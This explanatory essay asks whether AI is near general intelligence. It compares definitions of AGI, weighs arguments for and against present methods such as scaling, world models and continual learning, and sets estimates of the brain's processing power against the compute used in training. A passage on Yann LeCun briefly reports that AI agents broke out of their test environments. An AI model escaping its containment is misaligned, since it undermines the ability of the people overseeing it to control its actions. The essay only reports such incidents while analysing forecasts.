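# Is AI close to general intelligence? Capability growth, processing power and the dangers of narrow systems

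## What general intelligence means and what would count as being near it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive work. Researchers have never agreed on how much a machine must do to count as AGI, and their disagreement became public in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether they agreed (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X three days later.

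Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Neither he nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, which is the main complaint in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Huang did have a yardstick in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said it already could, but in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*. His September post didn't mention the billion-dollar company. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, didn't have a financial reason to declare AGI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Brockman was vaguer. When reporters asked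 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

It is hard to call either man wrong, because whether Astra or any other system is AGI depends on the definition, and the definitions differ a lot.

### Narrow and general systems

An AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Developers train it by running examples through the function and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the outputs. They then usually freeze the numbers, so a model in use does not change with experience as a person does.

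A face matcher is a narrow system, meaning one built for a single kind of task. It turns each of two photographs into a list of numbers, measures how close the lists are, and reports a match if they are closer than some threshold. It can search millions of faces faster than any person could, but it cannot read the name on a passport. A language-model agent can do different kinds of task without anyone building a new system for each. It combines a model trained to predict the next word of a text with a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman described Astra working through spreadsheets, filling out forms and moving across web pages.

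A system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but could barely write a coherent paragraph. A narrow system can therefore be highly capable, and it can certainly be harmful.

To compare systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark measures the model and its harness together. Astra's result on one set of unfamiliar puzzles, for example, rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness changed. Today's models also have what researchers call a jagged profile. Kahn explains that they beat most people at mathematics or factual recall but trail ordinary people at learning from experience or keeping long-term memories. The choice of definition matters so much because a model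 with such uneven abilities can meet one definition of general intelligence and fall well short of another.

### One imagined system, many verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that proves hard theorems and writes excellent software. It learns little from experience, so it repeats its mistakes, and it has no body, so it cannot mend a pipe. Is it AGI?

A system that is bad at acquiring knowledge after its makers finish it would not count as a general intelligence by the earliest known use of the term. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, wrote of systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain. They would be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and people could use them in essentially any phase of operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. A system that can't learn well after it is finished would do poorly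 at every job that someone must learn on site, and "essentially any" leaves little room for an exception that large.

Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase for a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who wanted to distinguish their ambition from the programs of the day, each of which did one thing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the book's definition. An AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve new problems that it did not know about at its creation. The imagined system probably fails the last requirement, although the wording is loose enough that a defender could argue a brand-new theorem is exactly such a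 problem. Nobody has said what a "reasonable degree" amounts to.

Older ideas of a generally intelligent machine included physical work. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a test often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. The imagined system can't grease a car or make coffee. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the definition narrowed from any task a person can do, to any task a person can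 do at a computer, to most of the economically valuable tasks a person can do at a computer. The imagined system comes closer to meeting each successive definition, though its abilities stay the same.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The imagined system very likely falls short if all paid work counts, including nursing and roofing, but it might pass if only computer work counts, since "most" allows it to be very bad at many tasks. OpenAI has also used other definitions. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. For a time, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that clause,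 whether the imagined system qualified would depend partly on what customers would pay for it, which has little to do with intelligence.

In 2023, DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris graded AI systems on two scales instead of giving a single yes or no. One scale rates performance from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", and the other labels the system as narrow or general. The imagined system would get a very high grade as a narrow mathematician and programmer and a much lower one as a general system. "Emerging" seems about right for the lower grade, because the researchers gave it to the chatbots of 2023, whose numbers also stayed frozen. Two grades are more informative than a yes or no, but the scheme is incomplete because the researchers did not say which tasks to use, or how many a system must manage before it stops being narrow.

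Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind and with Legg among them, went further in March 2026 by listing ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same tasks to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then work out what percentage of the people the machine beats on each faculty. A system below the human median on even one faculty has what they call a significant cognitive weakness. The imagined system falls below the median on learning. It may also lose marks on generation, which includes motor movements and so again brings in some physical ability.

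François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, would judge the imagined system more harshly. He argues that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new skills, not in what it already knows. By that standard, the system's theorems would be almost no evidence of intelligence if it needed a huge number of training examples to produce them.

Legg later set a bar that sounds easier to meet, asking only that a machine do the sorts of mental task that ordinary people usually can. Kahn quotes him calling this "the natural minimum bar". The imagined system can fail at plumbing, which isn't a mental task, and it gets no credit for research mathematics, which most people can't do. But people usually learn from their mistakes, so if the system can't, it misses the bar despite its superhuman abilities.

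At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. If open-ended range is the only requirement, the imagined system easily passes, provided it can discuss subjects other than code.

Most of the "no" verdicts come from weak learning, and only a few from the missing body, so the verdicts depend heavily on what counts as learning. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman argues that what matters is whether a system adapts to the person using it, and that it is a detail whether it stores memories in its internal numbers or in a "scratchpad" of written notes. The DeepMind taxonomy partly supports him, because it grades what a system accomplishes and ignores how. If the imagined system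 kept good notes on Monday and used them on Friday, several verdicts would start to change. But someone would have to provide evidence, beyond saying "we're there," that the notes work about as well as an ordinary person's learning does across many kinds of task.

### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

Some psychologists think the idea of general intelligence is mistaken. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that strength in one can mean weakness in another. Young children's minds change quickly, which makes them fast, flexible learners but poor long-term planners. She expects similar trade-offs in machines. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, questions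 the "g factor", a single underlying quantity that many researchers use to explain why people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. He thinks the tests mostly measure what a culture values and teaches at the time.

Even if Gopnik is right, we could still list things people can do and check whether a machine can do them. The ten-faculty proposal doesn't depend on a single quantity called intelligence, because it gives ten separate scores. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, instead list ten tasks and would treat success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

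I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it moves the argument to the choice of list.

 

One of the Marcus and Brundage tasks is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which few well-educated adults could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The DeepMind bar is also higher than it looks. By definition, half of all people reach the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (½ to the tenth power) would reach it on all ten. Abilities are correlated, so the real share is larger, but a machine could still miss the bar while being a better all-rounder than most people. No one can yet run the full check, because the available tests have large gaps, according to Burnell and colleagues, in attention, metacognition,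 social cognition and learning, the faculty that decides whether the imagined system qualifies.

### Three meanings of "near"

Someone who says AGI is near may mean that current systems are only slightly less capable than an AGI would be, that AGI will arrive soon at the present pace, or that few new ideas are needed to build it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Even the size of the gap depends on how one combines a system's uneven scores. A hypothetical system might beat 99% of people on nine faculties but only 10% on a tenth, learning. Its average percentile would be about 90, which seems to put it at general intelligence. But if every faculty must reach the human median, its score of 10 on learning leaves it far short.

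A large gap can also close quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, Chollet's latest set of unfamiliar puzzles, OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8% and Astra more than 60% with the standard harness. A forecast based on the size of that gap would have been badly wrong. A small gap may instead last for decades, if nine faculties out of ten come easily but nobody knows how to build the tenth. Forecasts based on the present pace assume that it will continue through the hardest part.

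Being near AGI can also mean that few ideas are missing. In April 2026 Brockman said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI", in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, which implies that the basic method already exists. Even if that is true, AGI could be many years away if the method needs far more chips and electricity than anyone can soon supply. The wait could also be short despite several missing ideas, if researchers, perhaps with AI's help, find them quickly.

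Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks something important is missing. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query; it would read far less than people do and learn much better. He and Brockman could agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about how near AGI is.

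## Arguments from principle about whether present methods can get there

Brockman and Bach disagree more about the method than about the scores. Developers build today's leading models in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next piece of a text. Then, in training by reward, they have it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever led to high scores.

Both men argue from how models and minds work, not from test results. Test results still matter, because each argument implies that machines will or won't be able to do certain things.

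### The brain, and one method for everything

Brains are physical objects, and they produce general intelligence. Nothing known in physics stops a machine from doing what a brain does, so a generally intelligent machine is possible. A discovery that thinking depends on a process no machine can reproduce would count against this argument, but nobody has made one. Goertzel also expects machines to pass the human level, which he told Musser is "an arbitrary point."

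Even leading critics of language models accept that AGI is possible. Gary Marcus doubts that language models will ever deliver the revolution their makers promised but thinks AGI could, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). But birds showed that flight was possible, and people who strapped on flapping wings still fell. Similarly, the possibility of AGI doesn't show that language models can reach it.

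A second argument, which does concern present methods, is that roughly the same kind of training has worked on text, images, speech and computer code. A method that works on such different material probably doesn't depend on a quirk of any one of them, so it should extend to the rest of cognitive work too. Brockman holds this view. In April 2026 he described speech, image generation and text as "all kind of one model" with small adjustments, and put OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*).

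Agüera y Arcas argues that the method should generalize well because predicting the next word of any text requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, since some patients with brain damage lose their language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

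The argument would be much weaker if some kind of cognitive work stopped improving however much developers trained on it, or needed a separate system. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is one small example of the second. OpenAI pulled back from it because it was expensive and belonged to a different technical line from the company's other models. Brockman said that two such lines are very hard to sustain when computing power is limited. But this is a problem of cost, and OpenAI could presumably have kept Sora going with more chips.

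Marcus rejects the premise itself. He told the Royal Society that "the mind is not one thing", and that predicting sequences is only one of the things a mind does. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind program that only predicts the structure of biological molecules. AlphaFold is good evidence that specialised systems can be excellent, but much weaker evidence that general ones can't be.

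### Barriers that fell and barriers that didn't

Perhaps the most popular argument that AI is close to general intelligence is inductive. Machines have repeatedly done things that critics said they could not do, so the remaining barriers will probably fall too.

AI has gained several abilities that experts had considered very difficult or out of reach. In 1994 the linguist Steven Pinker listed abilities of a four-year-old that posed some of the hardest engineering problems ever conceived: recognising a face, answering a question, lifting a pencil and walking across a room (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Machines now do the first two very well. In 2019 the best language models sometimes failed to count to ten. OpenAI's o3 model has since made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who chairs an international panel on AI safety, said that many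 experts, himself included, had thought this "out of reach until recently" (quoted in Gilbert + Tobin, *Final report of the IPCC of AI*).

The quickest reversal came in mathematics. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* said AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", but acknowledged that they were producing stunning results. The same month, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was no closer to a solution. A proof made with AI followed in November.

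When AI overcomes a supposed barrier, critics often name a new one. Musser describes the field redrawing the line between human and machine after chess, after Go and after chatbots. Sometimes the old line was in the wrong place, so redrawing it isn't necessarily cheating. Chess, for example, was a poor test of general intelligence. People use their general intelligence to play it, but programs won by searching through enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else. Open-ended conversation was a better test, because the systems that finally managed it could also write code and translate.

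Lists of tasks fixed in advance are one way to tell honest revision from moving the goalposts. Marcus and Brundage chose their ten tasks at the end of 2024, and Marcus hasn't changed that standard. On the day of Astra's release, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* points to an older list of 32 milestones, which Katja Grace and colleagues set out in a 2016 study. Counting hits and misses across a whole list is fairer than recalling only the most embarrassing failed predictions.

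The bigger problem with the induction is that the fallen barriers aren't a random sample. Most of them involve digital material, many examples, and answers that someone can mark right or wrong. Pinker's other two abilities, lifting a pencil and walking across a room, gave engineers trouble for much longer. If the remaining barriers differ from the fallen ones in these respects, the record is a weaker guide to them. The record still gives good reason to distrust anyone who claims AI will never do a particular well-defined mathematical or programming task.

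### Pattern matching and models of the world

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Marcus, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Training on prediction teaches a network the statistical patterns in its training data.
2. Such patterns are unreliable in situations unlike that data.
3. Ordinary life and work keep producing such situations.

So prediction alone will not yield general intelligence. Marcus says he described the second premise in 1998. His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules and symbols like those in algebra or a computer program. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a scholarly version of the case, Belle and Marcus argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need".

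Marcus likes to cite the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A short program solves it for any number of discs. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he recalls a 2025 paper in which Apple researchers found that language models solved the puzzle with a few discs but broke down completely with more. If the models had grasped the rule, extra discs should have made the solution longer but no harder to understand. However, most people would also lose their place in a sequence of a thousand moves, and a model that can run code can write the short program. A February 2026 study, described in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, claims more broadly that the design of language models makes them inherently prone to losing track of information they need.

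A network that copes reliably with the unfamiliar would count against Marcus's position, and Astra came fairly close in September 2026. ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's puzzles, reported that Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of games it had never seen. In one game it noted the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of some mechanisms, then worked out which control did what. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system "pretty impressive" and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models. He said the key unknown is how robust the ability is. He expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world and did not accept the puzzle scores as proof of AGI.

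Whether Astra vindicates Marcus depends on where the symbols came from. If OpenAI's engineers built in special machinery for them, he was right that networks need help. If the symbols emerged from ordinary training, he was right that intelligence needs symbols but wrong that present methods can't supply them. Marcus complains that little is known about how Astra works, so the question is open. He also argues that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while publicly crediting scale. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) summarises this claim, using Anthropic's Claude Code as the example. He risks counting every success as symbolic and every failure as neural, in which case no result could count against him.

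Case and Danger test the remedy more directly in a small experiment, reported in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They wrote a puzzle-solver with no neural network and combined it with a leading neural system, and the two did better together than either did alone. This is encouraging for Marcus but not decisive, since any two solvers that fail on different puzzles tend to do better when combined.

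Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that an agent can plan only if it can predict the results of its actions. Because people leave most common knowledge out of what they write, he thinks a system that learns mainly from text won't be able to predict physical consequences well enough to plan. He considers language models essentially a dead end and thinks developers should instead train world models on video, sound and other sensory data. "If you have such a world model", he said in remarks that Brown University (2026) published, "you can use that for planning". LeCun had earlier publicly mocked the idea that AI was hitting a wall, as Marcus noted in Fortune (2025).

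The idea of a world model is much older than the dispute. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a feature on world models, recounts this history and describes a 2024 study that fits LeCun's view. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi trips. It gave sensible routes but performed badly when a trip required a detour, as if it had learned the directions without learning the map. The study tested one model trained on a narrow set of data, so we can't infer from it how the much larger systems of late 2026 would do.

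Melanie Mitchell has a different worry, which applies to LeCun's alternative. She says the term "world model" has come to stand for everything that existing AI lacks. Researchers don't know what such a model would have to represent, or whether representing physical reality would produce flexible intelligence. LeCun's premise about text is also somewhat out of date, since companies now train single models on text, images and sound together, though predicting the next frame of a video is still different from predicting what will happen if you push the glass.

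LeCun left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. In July, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he still thought language models were a dead end. In October, he said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that recent incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments came from "leaky and horribly designed" containment, and that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them. A language-based system that planned well in unfamiliar physical surroundings would be strong evidence against his view. Astra's puzzles are unfamiliar, but they are small worlds with exact rules, so folding laundry is a fairer test.

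Chollet makes a narrower argument than either, that making models bigger mostly adds memorised skill. *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) states that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". But according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he expected the field to turn to systems that adapt to new problems and develop their own solutions, somewhat as programmers do, and he never concluded that AI as a whole was stuck. Astra's results on his latest puzzles therefore count against the view that machines cannot adapt, but are fairly consistent with Chollet's argument. Refuting him would require similar results from a larger pretrained model with nothing added.

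### Eight limitations

Marcus and LeCun want a change of method. People who expect present methods to succeed also have a list of what is missing, and theirs may be more useful because they have no wish to exaggerate it. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) collected such a list for *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with its research staff. They mostly chose experts who think that scaling up language models will be enough, so the list doesn't represent the whole field.

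The research summarised in AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) concluded that, as of September 2025, AI could not automate cognitive work on a large scale. It identified eight limitations, with signs of progress to watch for. The public summary discusses these limitations under six headings.

| Limitation | What the experts saw in 2025 | Evidence that would show progress |
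|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Expert-level work in mathematics and code, weaker work where nobody can easily check the answer | Official wins in contests that no machine can grade, such as essay prizes |
| Long tasks | People kept an advantage on tasks of more than a few hours | Longer tasks completed, including outside software; signs in a model's written reasoning that it keeps itself on task |
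| Complex environments | Claude ran a vending machine and made no profit | Better results in field tests of this sort |
| Reliability | Confident false statements, and small errors that pile up | Better scores on tests of long reasoning and of invented facts |
| Adaptability | Little learning on the job | Better use of long contexts; models that update their own numbers outside the laboratory |
| Original insight | AI-written papers that recycled ideas or chased dull ones | More AI hypotheses that survive testing; AI papers in top journals |

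Reliability, self-correction and the ability to complete long tasks are connected. Suppose a system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes. It will finish a hundred steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the hundredth power), so even a low error rate can ruin a long task. Fewer errors or better self-correction would help.

Some of the list is now out of date. METR, the research group whose measurements the institute cited on long tasks, put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, so "a few hours" no longer holds for software. Original insight has changed even more, at least in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, which is hard to call recycling. Goertzel, who uses Astra, nevertheless told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and only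 does faster what he could do himself. The other limitations the institute listed have been more persistent, and of these, adaptability matters most for the definitions of AGI.

### Learning after training

People become good at a job largely by doing it, often for years, and much of what they learn is hard to put into words. If a model whose weights don't change after training can't acquire that kind of skill, it can't match people across the range of work, however much it knew at the start. Some experts AISI interviewed thought AGI would be impossible without such continual learning.

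Part of the same problem is that today's AI lacks durable memory that changes how it works the next time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes its memory capacity and working memory as vastly superhuman, and a model can take in several books at once and refer to any page. But when the session ends, the model keeps nothing unless the software around it has saved it.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three ways a model might achieve continual learning. It can learn from material within its current session, or use features that store information between sessions. Both methods are widely used. The third, updating the model's weights after release, is still being researched. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* calls continual learning a capability that "largely doesn't exist yet" in language models.

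The dispute is about how well written notes can substitute for memory. An employee who forgot everything overnight but read an excellent diary each morning would know that a certain client hates phone calls. He probably wouldn't have the feel for negotiating that his colleagues got from doing it two hundred times. But a machine can read ten years of diaries in a minute, and nobody has shown that this can't make up for the lost experience.

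Researchers could settle much of this debate by putting an AI system in one job for six months alongside new human employees and seeing whether it improves as they do. One-time tests can't detect such improvement, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to follow systems over time.

### Rewards for answers that are easy to check

Training by reward requires a score for every attempt. A computer can run a program against tests or check a formal proof in seconds, thousands of times a day. It's harder to score a business strategy, whose results may take years to appear and may depend more on luck than on the strategy. Abilities should therefore grow fastest where attempts are easy to check. Much work is hard to check, so reward training could produce systems that are brilliant at some tasks and mediocre at the rest. AISI reports this pattern, and Marcus expected it of Astra too.

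The year's results in mathematics fit the argument, because a proof is about as checkable as any work can be. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, however difficult, is therefore no evidence that AI can choose a good strategy for a hospital.

Still, a task may seem hard to verify partly because the models attempting it are weak. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested twelve models released over three years on one task, reproducing a piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. Finer scoring, though, showed a steady upward trend that was visible years before the ability seemed to appear. This is a single task with a known answer, but it suggests that pass-or-fail grading can hide a lot of progress. Wins in human-judged contests would be stronger evidence against the argument,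 provided the judges didn't know which entries came from machines.

### Does intelligence need a body?

One argument is that people get their common sense by handling things and moving about, and that no amount of text can replace this experience. On this view, a system without it will reason badly even when the work is purely cognitive.

Some researchers have acted on a similar argument. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that Louis Castricato had spent nearly eight years on language models when he began to feel he was hitting a dead end. Mitchell observes that language models make many errors on questions about space or physical scenes, such as questions about a map a user has uploaded. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, notes that nobody designed language models for everyday jobs such as folding clothes.

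Machines without bodies have proved famous theorems, so a body isn't necessary for every kind of hard thinking. It may be necessary for some kinds, or video may be a good enough substitute, as LeCun more or less assumes in his research programme. If a system that had never controlled a body matched ordinary people at predicting spills, judging whether a sofa will fit up the stairs and rerouting around a closed bridge, the argument that general intelligence requires a body would be much weaker.

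### Which abilities to watch

These arguments are most useful for choosing what to measure. Someone persuaded by Marcus should check whether Astra's symbolic models still work in messy settings. The arguments about learning are a reason to measure improvement over months in one job, and those about reward are a reason to measure performance on work that only people can judge. Another record in a programming contest would be little evidence about any of these.

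None of the arguments includes a date, and people who give one do so on other grounds. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out". Two years later he praised Astra. Brockman expects AGI "within the next couple years", but the success of one method across many fields doesn't imply that AGI is two years away rather than twenty.

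More evidence may not bring the two sides together. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* argues that rival forecasts about the automation of AI research rest on different assumptions about how research works, and that new data may not settle which forecast is right. The two sides also read Astra differently in September, when Brockman took it as a sign that AGI was here and Marcus took it as support for symbolic methods. Estimating when AGI will arrive, rather than whether it is possible, requires a quantity that changes at a known rate, and forecasters have usually started with processing power.

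## Comparing the processing power of computers and brains

Forecasters first compared processing power because they reasoned that the computers people can buy do more computing each year, so machines should match people at about the time computers can do as much per second as a brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected this around 2010. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

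He watched hardware because what computers could do had improved about as fast as researchers got faster machines. In robot vision, a computer doing a million instructions per second could track a white line, and one doing 100 million could follow a road.

Moravec estimated the brain's processing power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second (a 1 followed by 14 zeros), and his hardware forecast was fairly accurate. By 2020, Nvidia's V100 AI chip cost about $10,000 and could perform up to 10¹⁴ operations per second, but having that much processing power did not give its buyers a machine with human-level intelligence.

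### Estimating the brain's speed

Moravec based his figure on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and robot-vision programs did similar work. About ten times a second, the retina sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

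Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power he assigned to the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply roughly the same fraction of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the check is weak. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

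Other estimates count connections. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and did a more careful version. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums or multiplications on a pair of numbers. His estimate goes like this:

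1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.
2. An average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second.
3. A computer needs perhaps 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal.

The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought this range could plausibly cover learning too, and guessed that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals would add little, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precise. He thought 10¹⁵ would probably be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance a computer would need more than 10²¹.

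He also reworked the retina method, with discouraging results. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can, for example, anticipate movement and adjust to different light. Neural networks that predict the firing of its cells need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The estimate for the whole brain also depends on whether one scales up by volume, number of neurons, number of synapses or energy use. Across these measures, Moravec's retina figure scales to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, and the neural network figure scales to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰.

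A third approach is to simulate the brain itself. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimate the processing power needed, which depends almost entirely on how much detail is copied. Their estimates are about 10¹⁵ operations per second for a model of groups of neurons, 10¹⁸ for a network of individually firing neurons, 10²² for a model of the neurons' detailed electrical behaviour, and 10⁴³ for a simulation of single molecules.

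Carlsmith's question is easier, because he asks only how much processing power is enough to do what a brain does, by any method. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks is enough to build a bridge, but a better engineer might use far fewer.

Neuroscience can't yet narrow these ranges much. By 1986, scientists had mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons. Yet *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the full version of his study, notes that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

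### Thirty years of thinking

Even an exact figure for the brain's speed would only show how much computing power it takes to run a mind. Developers must first train one, which takes far more computation. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture, but training it took 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. It would be fairer to compare a whole training run with all the computation a brain does while a person grows up.

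Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Training Google's language model PaLM, released in 2022, took more than that, about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. Training the biggest models now takes something like 10²⁶, though developers rarely publish exact numbers.

| Assumed speed of the brain (operations per second) | Total over 30 years | A training run of 10²⁶ operations, by comparison |
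|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 10²² | 10,000 times as large |
| 10¹⁵ (his best guess) | 10²⁴ | 100 times as large |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of his range) | 10²⁶ | About equal |
| 10²¹ (a level he thinks unlikely to be necessary) | 10³⁰ | 10,000 times too small |

So unless the brain's figure lies well above Carlsmith's range, developers have already spent a human lifetime's worth of operations on a single model.

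### Biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra built the most ambitious forecast of this type. In 2020 she asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on impact, it doesn't quite match any of the usual definitions of AGI. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing her work, that the numbers were "very much in flux".

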